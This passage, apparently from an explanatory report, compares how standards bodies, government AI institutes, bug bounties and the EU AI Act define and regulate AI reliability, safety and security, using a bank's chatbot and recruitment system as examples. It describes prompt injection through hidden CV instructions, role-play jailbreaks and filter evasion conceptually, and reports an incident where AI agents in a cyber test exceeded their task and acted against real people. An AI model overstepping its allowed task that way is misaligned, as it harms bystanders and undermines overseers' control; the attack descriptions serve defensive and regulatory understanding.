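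Piao and colleagues found eight companies, including OpenAI at the time, that sent AI problems to a separate form or email address instead of a bounty program and paid nothing for the reports. These substitutes also give reporters less assurance of a response. About two-thirds of the bounty and disclosure policies that mention AI commit the company to some timetable for responding, but someone who presses a feedback button under a bad answer usually gets no such commitment and can't tell whether anyone has read the report.

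A bounty is only one way for these companies to assign responsibility. A content team may measure toxic answers every week and retrain the model when they increase, which would address a tendency better than individual reports. In Google's rules, the phrase "inherent to product features" describes abuse risks that the programme pays people to find, although Piao and colleagues quote it as a typical reason for excluding content safety.

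Outsiders can't check this defence. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies track content problems through dedicated reporting channels and share data with outside researchers, who could then study how much harm gets through. Their recommendations don't include adding these problems to bug bounties.

Ownership is even less clear when one company builds on another's model. A researcher who hijacks the bank's agent may not know which supplier's model it runs on, or whether the fault lies in the model or in the permissions the bank gave the agent. Nearly half of the model suppliers in the study had rules that addressed AI flaws, compared with 17 per cent of the other companies. Piao and colleagues want companies like the bank either to forward reports of these flaws or to name their suppliers.

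Forwarding would not help with the wrong mortgage fee. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft don't know what the bank charges, and none of them would normally treat the error as a vulnerability. A customer who notices the wrong fee will probably use the feedback button in the chat window, if there is one. The bank has to make sure those messages reach the mortgage team.

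## NIST and other standards bodies: separate definitions and shared institutions

A company that doesn't want to rely on its suppliers' definitions can use a standards body's. NIST, the US standards agency, treats reliability, safety and security as separate properties of an AI system. The government institutes that test AI models are harder to classify. The British and American institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025, though much of their work still concerns harm to people.

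### NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI

NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. One chapter, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. Three of them are "valid and reliable", "safe", and "secure and resilient". The other four cover accountability and transparency, explainability, privacy, and fairness. NIST took many of the definitions from ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies.

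*Reliability* means performing "as required, without failure" over a set period and in specified conditions. Failure becomes more likely as the period gets longer. If a bank's chatbot states fees correctly in 99.9 per cent of its answers, and its mistakes are independent, its chance of giving 1,000 answers without an error is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

*Validation* means confirming with objective evidence that a system meets the requirements of a specific use. A guardrail that works dependably on social media posts isn't validated for a bank until somebody has tested it on the bank's conversations.

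*Accuracy*, which contributes to validity, is closeness to the true values "or the values accepted as being true". Under this definition, an answer that matches an outdated price list could count as accurate while the bank still accepts the list. NIST also wants accuracy figures to come with a realistic test set and details of the method, so Amazon's advertised accuracy figure of "up to 99 per cent" would not be enough by itself.

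NIST defines a *safe* system as one that does not endanger "human life, health, property, or the environment" under defined conditions. Because this includes property, a wrong mortgage fee could be a safety failure if it costs a customer enough. An insult usually endangers none of these, so a filter for rude language may have little to do with safety by this definition.

Much like Lin and colleagues, NIST defines a *secure* system as one that maintains confidentiality, integrity and availability. A *resilient* system withstands unexpected events, or at least fails gracefully. NIST counts resilience as part of security, which also covers preventing, responding to and recovering from attacks.

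NIST's diagram shows "valid and reliable" as the base for the other characteristics. A chatbot that misquotes fees is therefore untrustworthy, no matter how hard it is to hack. The diagram places "accountable and transparent" alongside all the others. Compliance isn't on the list, but the bank's failure to keep records for its regulator would fit best under accountability.

The categories overlap most over *robustness*, the ability to keep performing in varied circumstances. NIST discusses it under "valid and reliable", but also expects a robust system to limit harm to people in unexpected settings. It links robustness to resilience, which extends to abuse and misuse of a model. If a fraudster uses role-play to get a model to write a letter for cheating a pensioner, reliability, safety and security are all involved. A bank that assigned work by NIST's headings would still have to decide which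 team handled that case.

### The trade-offs NIST accepts

NIST warns that improving one characteristic can make another worse. Making a system easier to interpret may reduce privacy or the accuracy of its predictions. Techniques that protect privacy can also reduce accuracy when data is scarce, which may affect fairness. Accuracy and robustness can conflict too. None of NIST's examples is a direct conflict between safety and security, although Qi and colleagues describe such conflicts.

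A bank might face the privacy trade-off if it removed names and other personal details from messages before a self-harm classifier scanned them. The classifier would expose less about customers, but it might miss a message whose meaning depended on those details. NIST says measurements can show such a trade-off but can't settle it, because the answer depends on what the people involved value. It asks organisations to make the choice openly and justify it.

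NIST also writes that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". This is a good reason not to average a guardrail's scores. A product that scores 98 per cent for detecting hate speech and 40 per cent for detecting planted instructions would average 69 per cent, which is far from its score on either check.

The framework remains voluntary, and NIST is revising it, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page. One reason, according to NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) page, is that the White House told NIST in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST could remove the word "misinformation" without changing its definition of accuracy, so a wrong fee from a system would still count as inaccurate.

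### Different documents for errors and attacks

NIST's generative AI profile, published in July 2024, applies the framework to models that produce text, images and other content. It lists 12 risks, including *confabulation* (NIST's word for false content that a model states confidently), information security, hateful or violent content, data privacy and intellectual property. OWASP's list also covers false output and attacks, but OWASP calls them all security risks. Under NIST's profile, Air Canada's refund answer can be classed as confabulation rather than as a security failure.

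NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning deals only with attacks. The 2025 edition sorts them by what the attacker wants, can control and knows. The attacker may want to put a system out of service, corrupt its results, extract private information or, with a generative model, get around restrictions on its use. Some attackers can alter the training data, while others can only send questions or plant text where the model will read it. Their knowledge of the model's inner workings ranges from complete (*white-box*) to none (*black-box*).

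These categories separate two attacks that one filter often covers. In the penny payment, a fraudster wants to corrupt the answer, controls one line of text that the model reads, and may know nothing about the model. In the role-play jailbreak, the fraudster wants forbidden output and controls the question. A bank could also use these categories to ask what a supplier means by "blocks 95 per cent of attacks". An attacker with a copy of the filter can try thousands of wordings in private and send only one that passes, so a block rate measured against black-box attackers may be far too high for a filter that anyone can download.

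In November 2026 NIST published a draft of the next edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026). NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on agents and adds an index of them. The draft uses "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI" because of a presidential order of 29 September. *AI by any other name?* (Dickey) explains that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies still write "AI". Anyone searching for NIST's guidance has to try both terms.

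Two further projects extend NIST's existing cybersecurity guidance to AI. One is the Cyber AI Profile, which has three parts: securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* gives fraudulent emails and deepfakes as examples of such attacks. A guardrail on the bank's chatbot belongs mainly to the first part, since it does nothing about a deepfaked phone call to a cashier. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, notes that the profile adds to existing frameworks without replacing them. The firm also expects that regulators and plaintiffs may come to treat the profile as a benchmark.

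The other project, control overlays, adapts NIST's catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI. One control in that catalogue is *least privilege*, the principle behind the NCSC's advice to limit what a chatbot can read and do.

| NIST document | Main subject | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | Characteristics of trustworthy AI | Version 1.0 in use, revision under way |
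| Generative AI profile | 12 risks, including false output and information security | Published July 2024 |
| Adversarial machine learning taxonomy | Attacks and ways to reduce them | 2025 edition published, comments on the next draft due by 18 December 2026 |
| Cyber AI Profile | Security of AI, and AI in attack and defence | Preliminary draft, comments closed 30 January 2026 |
| Control overlays for AI | Security controls for particular uses | In development, with an update planned for NIST's workshop in January 2026 |

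### ISO/IEC and ETSI standards

ISO/IEC 22989, the 2022 ISO and IEC standard on AI terminology, defines reliability as consistent intended behaviour and results. Its definition of robustness requires a system to maintain its performance under "any" circumstances, while NIST's requires this only under "a variety" of circumstances. No guardrail could literally meet the ISO/IEC definition, because it would have to maintain its performance against every attack that anyone might invent.

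ISO/IEC 25059, a 2023 standard, gives a quality model for AI systems, which is a list of properties for developers to specify and measure. It places correct results under "functional suitability" and robustness under "reliability", and treats security as a separate property. The wrong mortgage fee would be a failure of functional correctness. A supplier could therefore sell a grounding check as a reliability product, while an engineer using ISO/IEC 25059 would classify the same check under functional suitability. The standard sets no minimum score for any of these properties, so the bank still has to decide how many wrong fees it will accept.

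The European standards body ETSI has a narrower standard, EN 304 223, which sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems. It is based on a British government code of practice. Its 13 principles cover a system from design to disposal, including supply chains, testing, updates and monitoring. They assign duties to the developer, the company that operates the system and whoever controls its data.

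This would help with the penny payment, because the bank would have to assess that threat, test for it and monitor the chatbot afterwards. It would do little about the mortgage fee, since a chatbot could meet every security requirement and still quote last year's prices. European bodies are writing a different set of standards to support the EU's AI Act.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

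ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the standard a guardrail supplier is most likely to advertise, because a company can be certified to it. arc42's *NIST AI RMF* page describes it as a certifiable management system that complements NIST's process for managing risk.

A *management system* is an organisation's policies, responsibilities and procedures, not a piece of software. The organisation first decides which of its activities the system will cover. It then sets objectives, assesses its AI risks, considers how its AI systems might affect people, and chooses controls to address what it finds. Managers must review the results and correct problems. An outside auditor checks documents, interviews staff and looks for evidence that the organisation follows its procedures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with smaller audits in between.

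The auditor checks whether a supplier followed and documented its own procedures, not how many attacks its guardrail stops. ISO/IEC 42001 contains no minimum detection rate, limit on false positives or standard set of attacks. Suppose a supplier's procedure requires a test before each release, and the latest test found a detection rate of 55 per cent. The supplier could still be certified if it recorded the result, assessed the risk and had the right manager accept it. A competitor with a rate of 95 per cent could fail the audit if it kept no records.

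Adding such a number would be hard. A rate for hate speech doesn't apply to a grounding check, and a threshold suitable for a bank might make a service for novelists unusable. A certificate of performance would have to name the product version, its settings, the test set and the acceptable error rates, and it would go out of date as attacks changed. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that supports continuous monitoring and updating as the security model for AI systems, which fits poorly with a single test every few years.

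The certificate is better evidence about compliance. ISO/IEC 42001 includes a control under which a company should keep event logs at least while a system is in use. An audit of the bank might have found that nobody had switched on the chatbot's logs, but the bank would need its own certificate for that. A supplier's certificate covers the supplier's organisation, and perhaps only one division of it. The bank should check the certificate's scope and ask separately for test results.

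### MLCommons measures hazards and attacks separately

MLCommons publishes benchmarks that measure performance. Its safety benchmark, AILuminate, tests a chatbot with 12,000 plain requests across 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime, self-harm, hate and privacy. MLCommons keeps these prompts secret so that developers can't train a model on them. Software checks whether each response breaks the benchmark's rules.

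Most of the grades compare a system with a reference built from other models. A system is graded "Good" if it gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many unsafe responses as the reference. If the reference gave unsafe responses to 3 per cent of prompts, a system could earn "Good" with 4.5 per cent, or 540 unsafe responses out of 12,000. Only the top grade, "Excellent", has an absolute limit, which requires less than 0.1 per cent of responses to be unsafe.

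Maple and colleagues ran the separate jailbreak benchmark on eight models. The main result is how much the share of unsafe responses changes when plain requests are turned into jailbreaks.

That change is misleading without the safety score. Suppose one model gives unsafe responses to 1 per cent of plain requests and 6 per cent of jailbreaks, while another gives them to 20 per cent of both. The second model shows no change, but it is much more dangerous on either kind of request. The change measures how much an attacker gains by using a jailbreak, and the safety score measures how much the attacker could get with plain requests.

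A bank could adapt this method to evaluate a guardrail by running both tests with the guardrail on and off, to see how much of the result came from the guardrail and how much from the model. It would also need a set of legitimate questions to measure false positives, and a separate test for errors such as quoting the wrong mortgage fee.

### The UK institute's change from safety to security

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said it would explore risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme ones, as quoted in The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed the institute's name to the AI Security Institute.

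The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announces a new team at the institute on criminal misuse, which would work with the Home Office. The institute would also start working with the defence ministry's scientists. It would now concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Yet Kyle also said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

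Critics paid more attention to the exclusion. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, told The Independent that a whole range of harms might go unaddressed. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". Khlaaf (2025), in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, welcomed the prospect of research into the risks of military AI, but warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could get systems approved before they were ready.

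Kyle (2025) answered part of the first criticism ten days later in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He wrote that his department would deal with bias through other programmes, including a competition for technical solutions to discrimination. So the government had moved the subject away from the institute that tests the most advanced models, but had not abandoned it.

In the same letter, Kyle used "security" to mean national security, which is much broader than protection against attackers and concerns how serious a harm is and whom it threatens. He wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. If a model helps somebody make a poison, a computer-security team might find nothing to repair, because the model may be working as designed, with its data and permissions intact. The institute would still treat the result as a serious security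 risk.

The AI Security Institute evaluates risks to national security and public safety, and also studies safeguards, alignment and control (ways to make models behave as intended and to contain them if they don't). It has compared the hacking abilities of open and closed models and run large experiments on how chatbots persuade people. Persuasion is close to the misinformation that Sunak mentioned, so the institute still studies some social questions under its new name.

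An accident in 2026 showed that a security institute still has to deal with failures that have no attacker. During a test of hacking ability, AI agents with internet access went beyond their assigned task and took sustained action against real people. Nobody had subverted the agents, but the AI Security Institute responded with measures a security team would use against an intruder. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it paused its highest-risk cyber tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. It resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October.

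### The US institute's two new names

NIST's US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations" had been used under the guise of national security and that standards would no longer limit innovators. CAISI would be industry's main contact for voluntary testing and focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also look for hidden malicious behaviour in rival countries' systems and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

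Unlike the British announcement, Lutnick's statement did not name any kind of test that the centre would stop. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw a move away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition. Carvao also found Lutnick's language "somewhat contradictory", because the centre was to hold systems to national security standards without using those standards to limit innovators. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, viewed the change more favourably, as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name.

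The testing record partly supports MacKenzie. The institute agreed to a research partnership with Scale AI in February 2025, before the renaming, and the partnership produced its first benchmark in October 2026, when the body had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). But Carvao's point is about priorities, and a surviving chemistry project isn't evidence of what the centre decided not to study.

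FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve a good or a harmful purpose. Scale tested about 30 models, which were generally right about half the time, and the best reached about 67 per cent. Models often identified a question as risky and answered it anyway. They were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

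A more accurate answer in this test is better for a student but more dangerous when given to somebody trying to make a weapon. A company that reported only reliability would count the rise from 50 to 67 per cent as progress, while a government tester would also want to know who could use the extra knowledge.

That extra help is called *uplift*, and the centre is now working on how to measure it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is a draft open for comment until 22 February 2027. Other parts of NIST measure how well AI does useful work. *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026) describes a programme that begins with quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST therefore tests for both usefulness and danger, but with different programmes and measures.

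A bank can't treat either government's tests as approval of its guardrail. The American agreements are voluntary, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the British institute has no legal power to make companies share their models. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) argues in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* that AI safety claims still rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from assessors they choose. That claim overlooks the two institutes' work on leading models, but it fairly describes what a bank will usually receive from a guardrail supplier.

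## The EU AI Act: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as separate duties

Unlike NIST's framework, the European Union's AI Act is binding law, and companies that break it can be fined. It bans some uses of AI and places its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems, such as those that sort job applications or decide who gets a loan. For these systems the Act lists accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity separately, so evidence that a system meets one requirement doesn't show that it meets the others.

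Most of the duties fall on the *provider*, the company that develops a system and sells or uses it under its own name. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses the system in its work. The bank's customer-service chatbot would not normally be high-risk, and the main duty is to make clear to customers that they are talking to a machine.

### The wording of Article 15

*Article 15*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. The detailed requirements differ for each property.

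The provider must state in the instructions for use the system's level of *accuracy* and how it was measured. The article sets no minimum level. A recruitment system that extracts applicants' work histories correctly 92 per cent of the time could be lawful if that level suits its purpose and the instructions state it. Even a system that is correct 97 per cent of the time would break the rule if its provider didn't declare its accuracy.

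*Robustness* means resilience to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its surroundings. For example, the software might read straight across a two-column CV and merge two jobs into one. Under the article, providers can use backups and fail-safe plans to achieve robustness. A provider that uses a guardrail therefore has to decide whether CVs go through unchecked or wait when the guardrail itself stops working.

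*Cybersecurity* means that AI systems are resilient to "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". The job applicant in the NCSC's example, who hides an instruction in a CV, is making such an attempt. The article doesn't mention prompt injection, but its list of attacks includes "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) finds that robustness and cybersecurity both require resilience against disruptions to performance. Robustness concerns unintentional disruptions, while cybersecurity concerns deliberate attacks. Lin and colleagues similarly separate noise on a line from an attacker who rewrites the message.

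The EU continued to treat cybersecurity separately from accuracy and robustness when it amended the Act in 2026. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system that meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. This does not extend to the article's accuracy and robustness requirements.

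The phrase "unauthorised third parties" makes jailbreaks by authorised users hard to classify. If a recruiter at the bank uses a jailbreak to make the system rank applicants by age, this probably isn't a cybersecurity failure under Article 15, although Lin and colleagues would class the jailbreak as one.

### Misuse and harmful output under Article 9

The recruiter's jailbreak fits better under risk management, since a provider can easily foresee that a recruiter might want younger staff. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider to identify risks to "health, safety or fundamental rights" and evaluate them both in normal use and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse".

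Most of what guardrail suppliers call safety also belongs here. The Act has no list of harm categories like Amazon's or Microsoft's. A summary that insults a disabled applicant matters under the Act because it may violate that person's rights, but a swear word that harms nobody probably doesn't matter.

Article 9 also requires the provider to first eliminate or reduce risks through the system's design, as far as technically feasible, and then control the ones it can't eliminate. A guardrail usually belongs to the second step. If a recruitment system can send rejection emails by itself, its provider should consider removing that ability before buying a filter to monitor it, which is close to the NCSC's advice on permissions.

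The remaining risk has to be acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole, so a guardrail's good average score would not make up for an unacceptable risk from one hazard.

Providers have to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". Suppose a provider sets a limit in advance that its guardrail may wrongly block no more than 1 per cent of honest CVs. If testers try 300 honest CVs and the guardrail blocks none, that is fairly strong evidence that it meets the limit, because a guardrail with a true rate of 1 per cent would do this only about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). To show the same for women, older applicants and people with foreign qualifications, the provider would need about 300 CVs from each group.

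### Dates and standards after the 2026 changes

The new rules entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They postponed most of the high-risk duties, which had been due to start days later.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans, such as those on some kinds of social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
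| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties, and the Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses such as recruitment, originally due on 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, originally due on 2 August 2027 |

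EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that national authorities also began enforcement in August. But no authority can yet penalise a provider for failing to meet Article 9 or 15.

A high-risk system that is on the market before the high-risk duties start to apply to it is exempt until its design changes significantly, so some systems may never have to comply. Systems meant for public authorities, however, have to comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption could discourage cautious providers from adding guardrails to older systems. If a guardrail added to an older recruitment system in 2028 counted as a significant change, the system would have to meet every high-risk duty.

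The EU postponed the duties partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, has it listed in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a listed standard has a *presumption of conformity*, meaning authorities assume the company meets the requirements the standard covers.

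The first such standard is EN 18286, on quality management, written by the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. It took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks new technology rules. The standard helps providers, but it covers their procedures, so following it creates no presumption that a system is accurate or secure.

The standards that matter more for guardrails are unfinished. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) was a draft out for comment in May. A list on Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, shows separate drafts for logging, human oversight and cybersecurity. In November the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how the standards bodies work. For now, a provider choosing a guardrail has no listed European standard that defines an "appropriate"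 detection rate.

### Models with systemic risk and the Code of Practice

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. The most capable count as having *systemic risk*, meaning they could cause serious harm across the EU. Article 55 requires their providers to test the models (including with adversarial methods), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyber-attack.

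A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. The European Commission notes that one of the code's three chapters, "Safety and Security", concerns only the small number of companies with the most advanced models. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) adds that it is relevant to the providers of those models "and not AI systems", so it does not apply to the bank's chatbot or to a recruitment system built on someone else's model.

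The chapter has separate commitments for safety and security, although its title joins them. The safety commitment covers measures that limit the harm a model can do, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests or filtering its inputs and outputs. These measures have to withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them, including jailbreaks. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarises the security commitment as protecting the model against unauthorised release, access or theft.

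The Code therefore treats a jailbreak as a safety problem, whereas Lin and colleagues treat it as a security problem. Neither commitment mainly concerns a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV to get an interview, because that harm is far too small to be systemic.

It makes sense to keep the two commitments in one chapter because safety work doesn't protect anyone from a person who steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The thief can run the model without any filter and train away its refusals. A company that planned the two separately might spend heavily on filters and leave the weights poorly guarded.

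Combining the jailbreak and theft problems could still blur who is responsible. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a provider has to assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. These responsibilities are divided by role, so the provider has to decide for itself whether one manager should own both problems.

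The blurring is probably worse outside the Code. A guardrail supplier might advertise its product as "aligned with the Safety and Security chapter". At most, that would mean the product filters for dangers such as help with biological weapons, not that it can find a hidden instruction in a CV.

### A bought guardrail in a recruitment system

Suppose a software company sells a bank a system that reads and ranks job applications, and the bank uses it to fill vacancies. The law firm Paul, Weiss names recruitment among the Act's listed high-risk uses, so the software company is the provider of a high-risk system and the bank is its deployer. The software company buys a guardrail from a third company to detect hidden instructions in CVs, check the system's summaries against the CVs, and mask personal details in the logs.

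| Duty | What the guardrail contributes | What the provider still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | A control for hidden instructions, with test results | Find the other risks and decide whether what remains is acceptable |
| Logs (Article 12) | Records of what it flagged and blocked | Record how the system ranked everybody else |
| Accuracy (Article 15) | Flags summaries that invent a qualification | Measure whether the ranking picks suitable people |
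| Robustness (Article 15) | Very little | Plan for misread files and for failures of the guardrail |
| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | Stops some hidden instructions | Limit permissions and protect the training data |
| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | Trends in blocked CVs and failed checks | Collect experience from employers and correct faults |

A guardrail does not fulfil several of the provider's other duties. The provider has to examine its training data for bias, design the system so that people can oversee it, run a quality management system and register the product in an EU database. It also has to write technical documentation, which must be ready before the system goes on sale, according to *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. For recruitment systems, the provider normally carries out the final conformity assessment itself, so it is possible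 that no outsider will look at the guardrail's test results before the first employer uses the system.

As deployer, the bank must follow the instructions for use, put competent people in charge of oversight, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must also tell staff representatives and applicants that it uses the system.

A guardrail can also create a new risk. Suppose the bank receives 20,000 applications, of which 40 contain hidden instructions. A guardrail with a detection rate of 95 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent stops 38 of the 40 and wrongly flags about 200 honest applicants. If the system rejects flagged CVs automatically, those 200 people lose a fair chance at a job. If a recruiter reads the flagged CVs instead, at five minutes each, the review takes about 20 hours and few honest applicants need to lose out.

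The mistakes may also affect some groups more than others. If the provider switched on a filter for sexual content, the filter might flag an applicant who had volunteered at a sexual health clinic or a charity for rape victims. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) notes that the technical documentation has to give accuracy for the specific groups on whom a system will be used. Reporting only an overall false-positive rate of 1 per cent would not be enough if the rate for one of those groups were 4 per cent.

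Masking personal details makes this harder to check, because the logs no longer show who the flagged applicants were. The 2026 amendments help by allowing providers and deployers to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias, but only under strict conditions. One condition is that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough.

### Who answers if the guardrail fails

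If the guardrail misses a hidden instruction and the bank interviews the wrong person, the software company is still the provider and has to show that its system's cybersecurity was appropriate. The European Commission's *Article 25* doesn't transfer the provider's duties to the company that supplied a component.

The article requires the two companies to have a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Since the 2026 amendments, breaching this duty can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or lower, for smaller companies). The amended text applies the fine to "providers and operators". The Act's definition of an operator doesn't mention component suppliers, so it is unclear whether a company that sold only a simple word filter could be fined.

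Suppliers of free, open-source components other than general-purpose models don't need an agreement. A provider that downloads such a guardrail has to do its own testing and has no right under this article to the developer's help.

For accuracy and robustness, Schnurr suggests that a supplier could disclose information such as average performance, how much it varies between settings, and what makes it worse. For cybersecurity, the information could include known vulnerabilities and patches. Some of this would help an attacker, so Schnurr proposes that the supplier could give the most sensitive details to a regulator or a trusted third party rather than to the provider. The current article doesn't include this option, because it requires the supplier to help the provider.

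Schnurr also wants the duty to apply only to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system. This is practical, because a provider may not know who supplied its supplier. It would also suit large technology companies, and the series in which the paper appeared had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. If the guardrail runs on another company's model, the provider would depend on the guardrail supplier to pass on any warning about that model.

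A supplier may try to avoid the duty by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms. Schnurr would allow this unless the supplier's behaviour shows that it knew of such a use and accepted it. Draft Commission guidance takes a similar approach to classifying multi-purpose AI systems. Paul, Weiss explain that a company's marketing, contracts and technical documents would all have to exclude high-risk uses consistently. Advertising a guardrail to personnel departments, for example, would be hard to reconcile with terms that exclude recruitment.

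The bank can also become a provider by accident. Adding its own guardrail to the recruitment system may count as a "substantial modification" if the original provider hadn't planned for the change and it affects the system's compliance. The bank would then take on the provider's duties. It would also take on those duties if its personnel department used a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants. The chatbot's maker would not have to help the bank if it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

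### Claims about AI Act compliance

No guardrail can ensure compliance with the Act, because a provider could install a perfect one and still break the law by failing to examine its training data. A supplier could fairly say that its product generates test results and records that a provider can use under Articles 9, 12 and 15.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a declared level of accuracy for the whole system. In a recruitment system, a groundedness check that compares a summary with a CV can't measure whether the system ranks applicants well. Microsoft's marketing promises that groundedness detection will make outputs reliable and accurate, and a provider might be tempted to rely on that promise to comply. But the promise concerns quality, not the law.

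Some vendors overstate what the law requires. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, tells readers that risk management must work with documentation, data governance, human oversight and monitoring "as a unified architecture, not as parallel compliance workstreams". Article 9 doesn't require this. Under it, providers must consider how the requirements affect each other and use what they learn from monitoring, so separate teams would have to share their findings, but they could do that with a monthly meeting and a shared spreadsheet. A reader who believed Secure Privacy's claim might buy a single platform that the law doesn't require.

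The Act's term "safety component" covers parts that prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. A filter for rude language in a recruitment system is therefore not a safety component, even if it is sold as a safety product. A guardrail that stops a talking toy from encouraging a child to do something dangerous might be one. If the toy also needs an outside assessment, the guardrail could itself count as a high-risk AI system.

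### Guardrails and logs as evidence

Suppliers can reply that regulators will want the kind of evidence their products generate. In *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*, Brinsa (2026) argues that authorities have moved from principles to asking which organisations can show compliance on request. Brinsa, a consultant, infers this largely from the agenda of a September meeting of the European AI Board. The agenda included enforcement priorities and recent incidents, but it is weak evidence of how regulators will behave.

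The Act's own text supports the suppliers better. High-risk systems must record events automatically, and providers must test against thresholds they set beforehand. A dated log of 38 blocked CVs, with a recruiter's decision on each, would convince an inspector much more than a written policy against hidden instructions with no test results or records to support it.

The provider needs access to that log, however, and Schnurr points out that one using a component over the internet typically has no access to records made on the supplier's side. The Act requires providers to keep only the logs under their control, so the written agreement should specify who stores the guardrail's records, for how long, and in how much detail.

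The strongest legal case for guardrails comes from a ban outside the high-risk rules, which took effect on 2 December 2026. A company may not sell an image generator that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce realistic sexual images of an identifiable person without consent, unless the generator has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent this reliably. The ban covers child sexual abuse material in the same way. The introduction to the amendments lists "runtime prompt guardrails" among the possible safeguards, along with cleaning the training data and teaching the model to refuse, so a guardrail could determine whether such a generator is legal to sell.

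Even here, the company must do more than install a filter. Its safeguards have to match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the forbidden images, including when users try foreseeable ways around them. It also has to correct misuse that it observes or that people report. To defend itself, it would need results from testers who tried to get past the filter and a record of what it changed after they succeeded.
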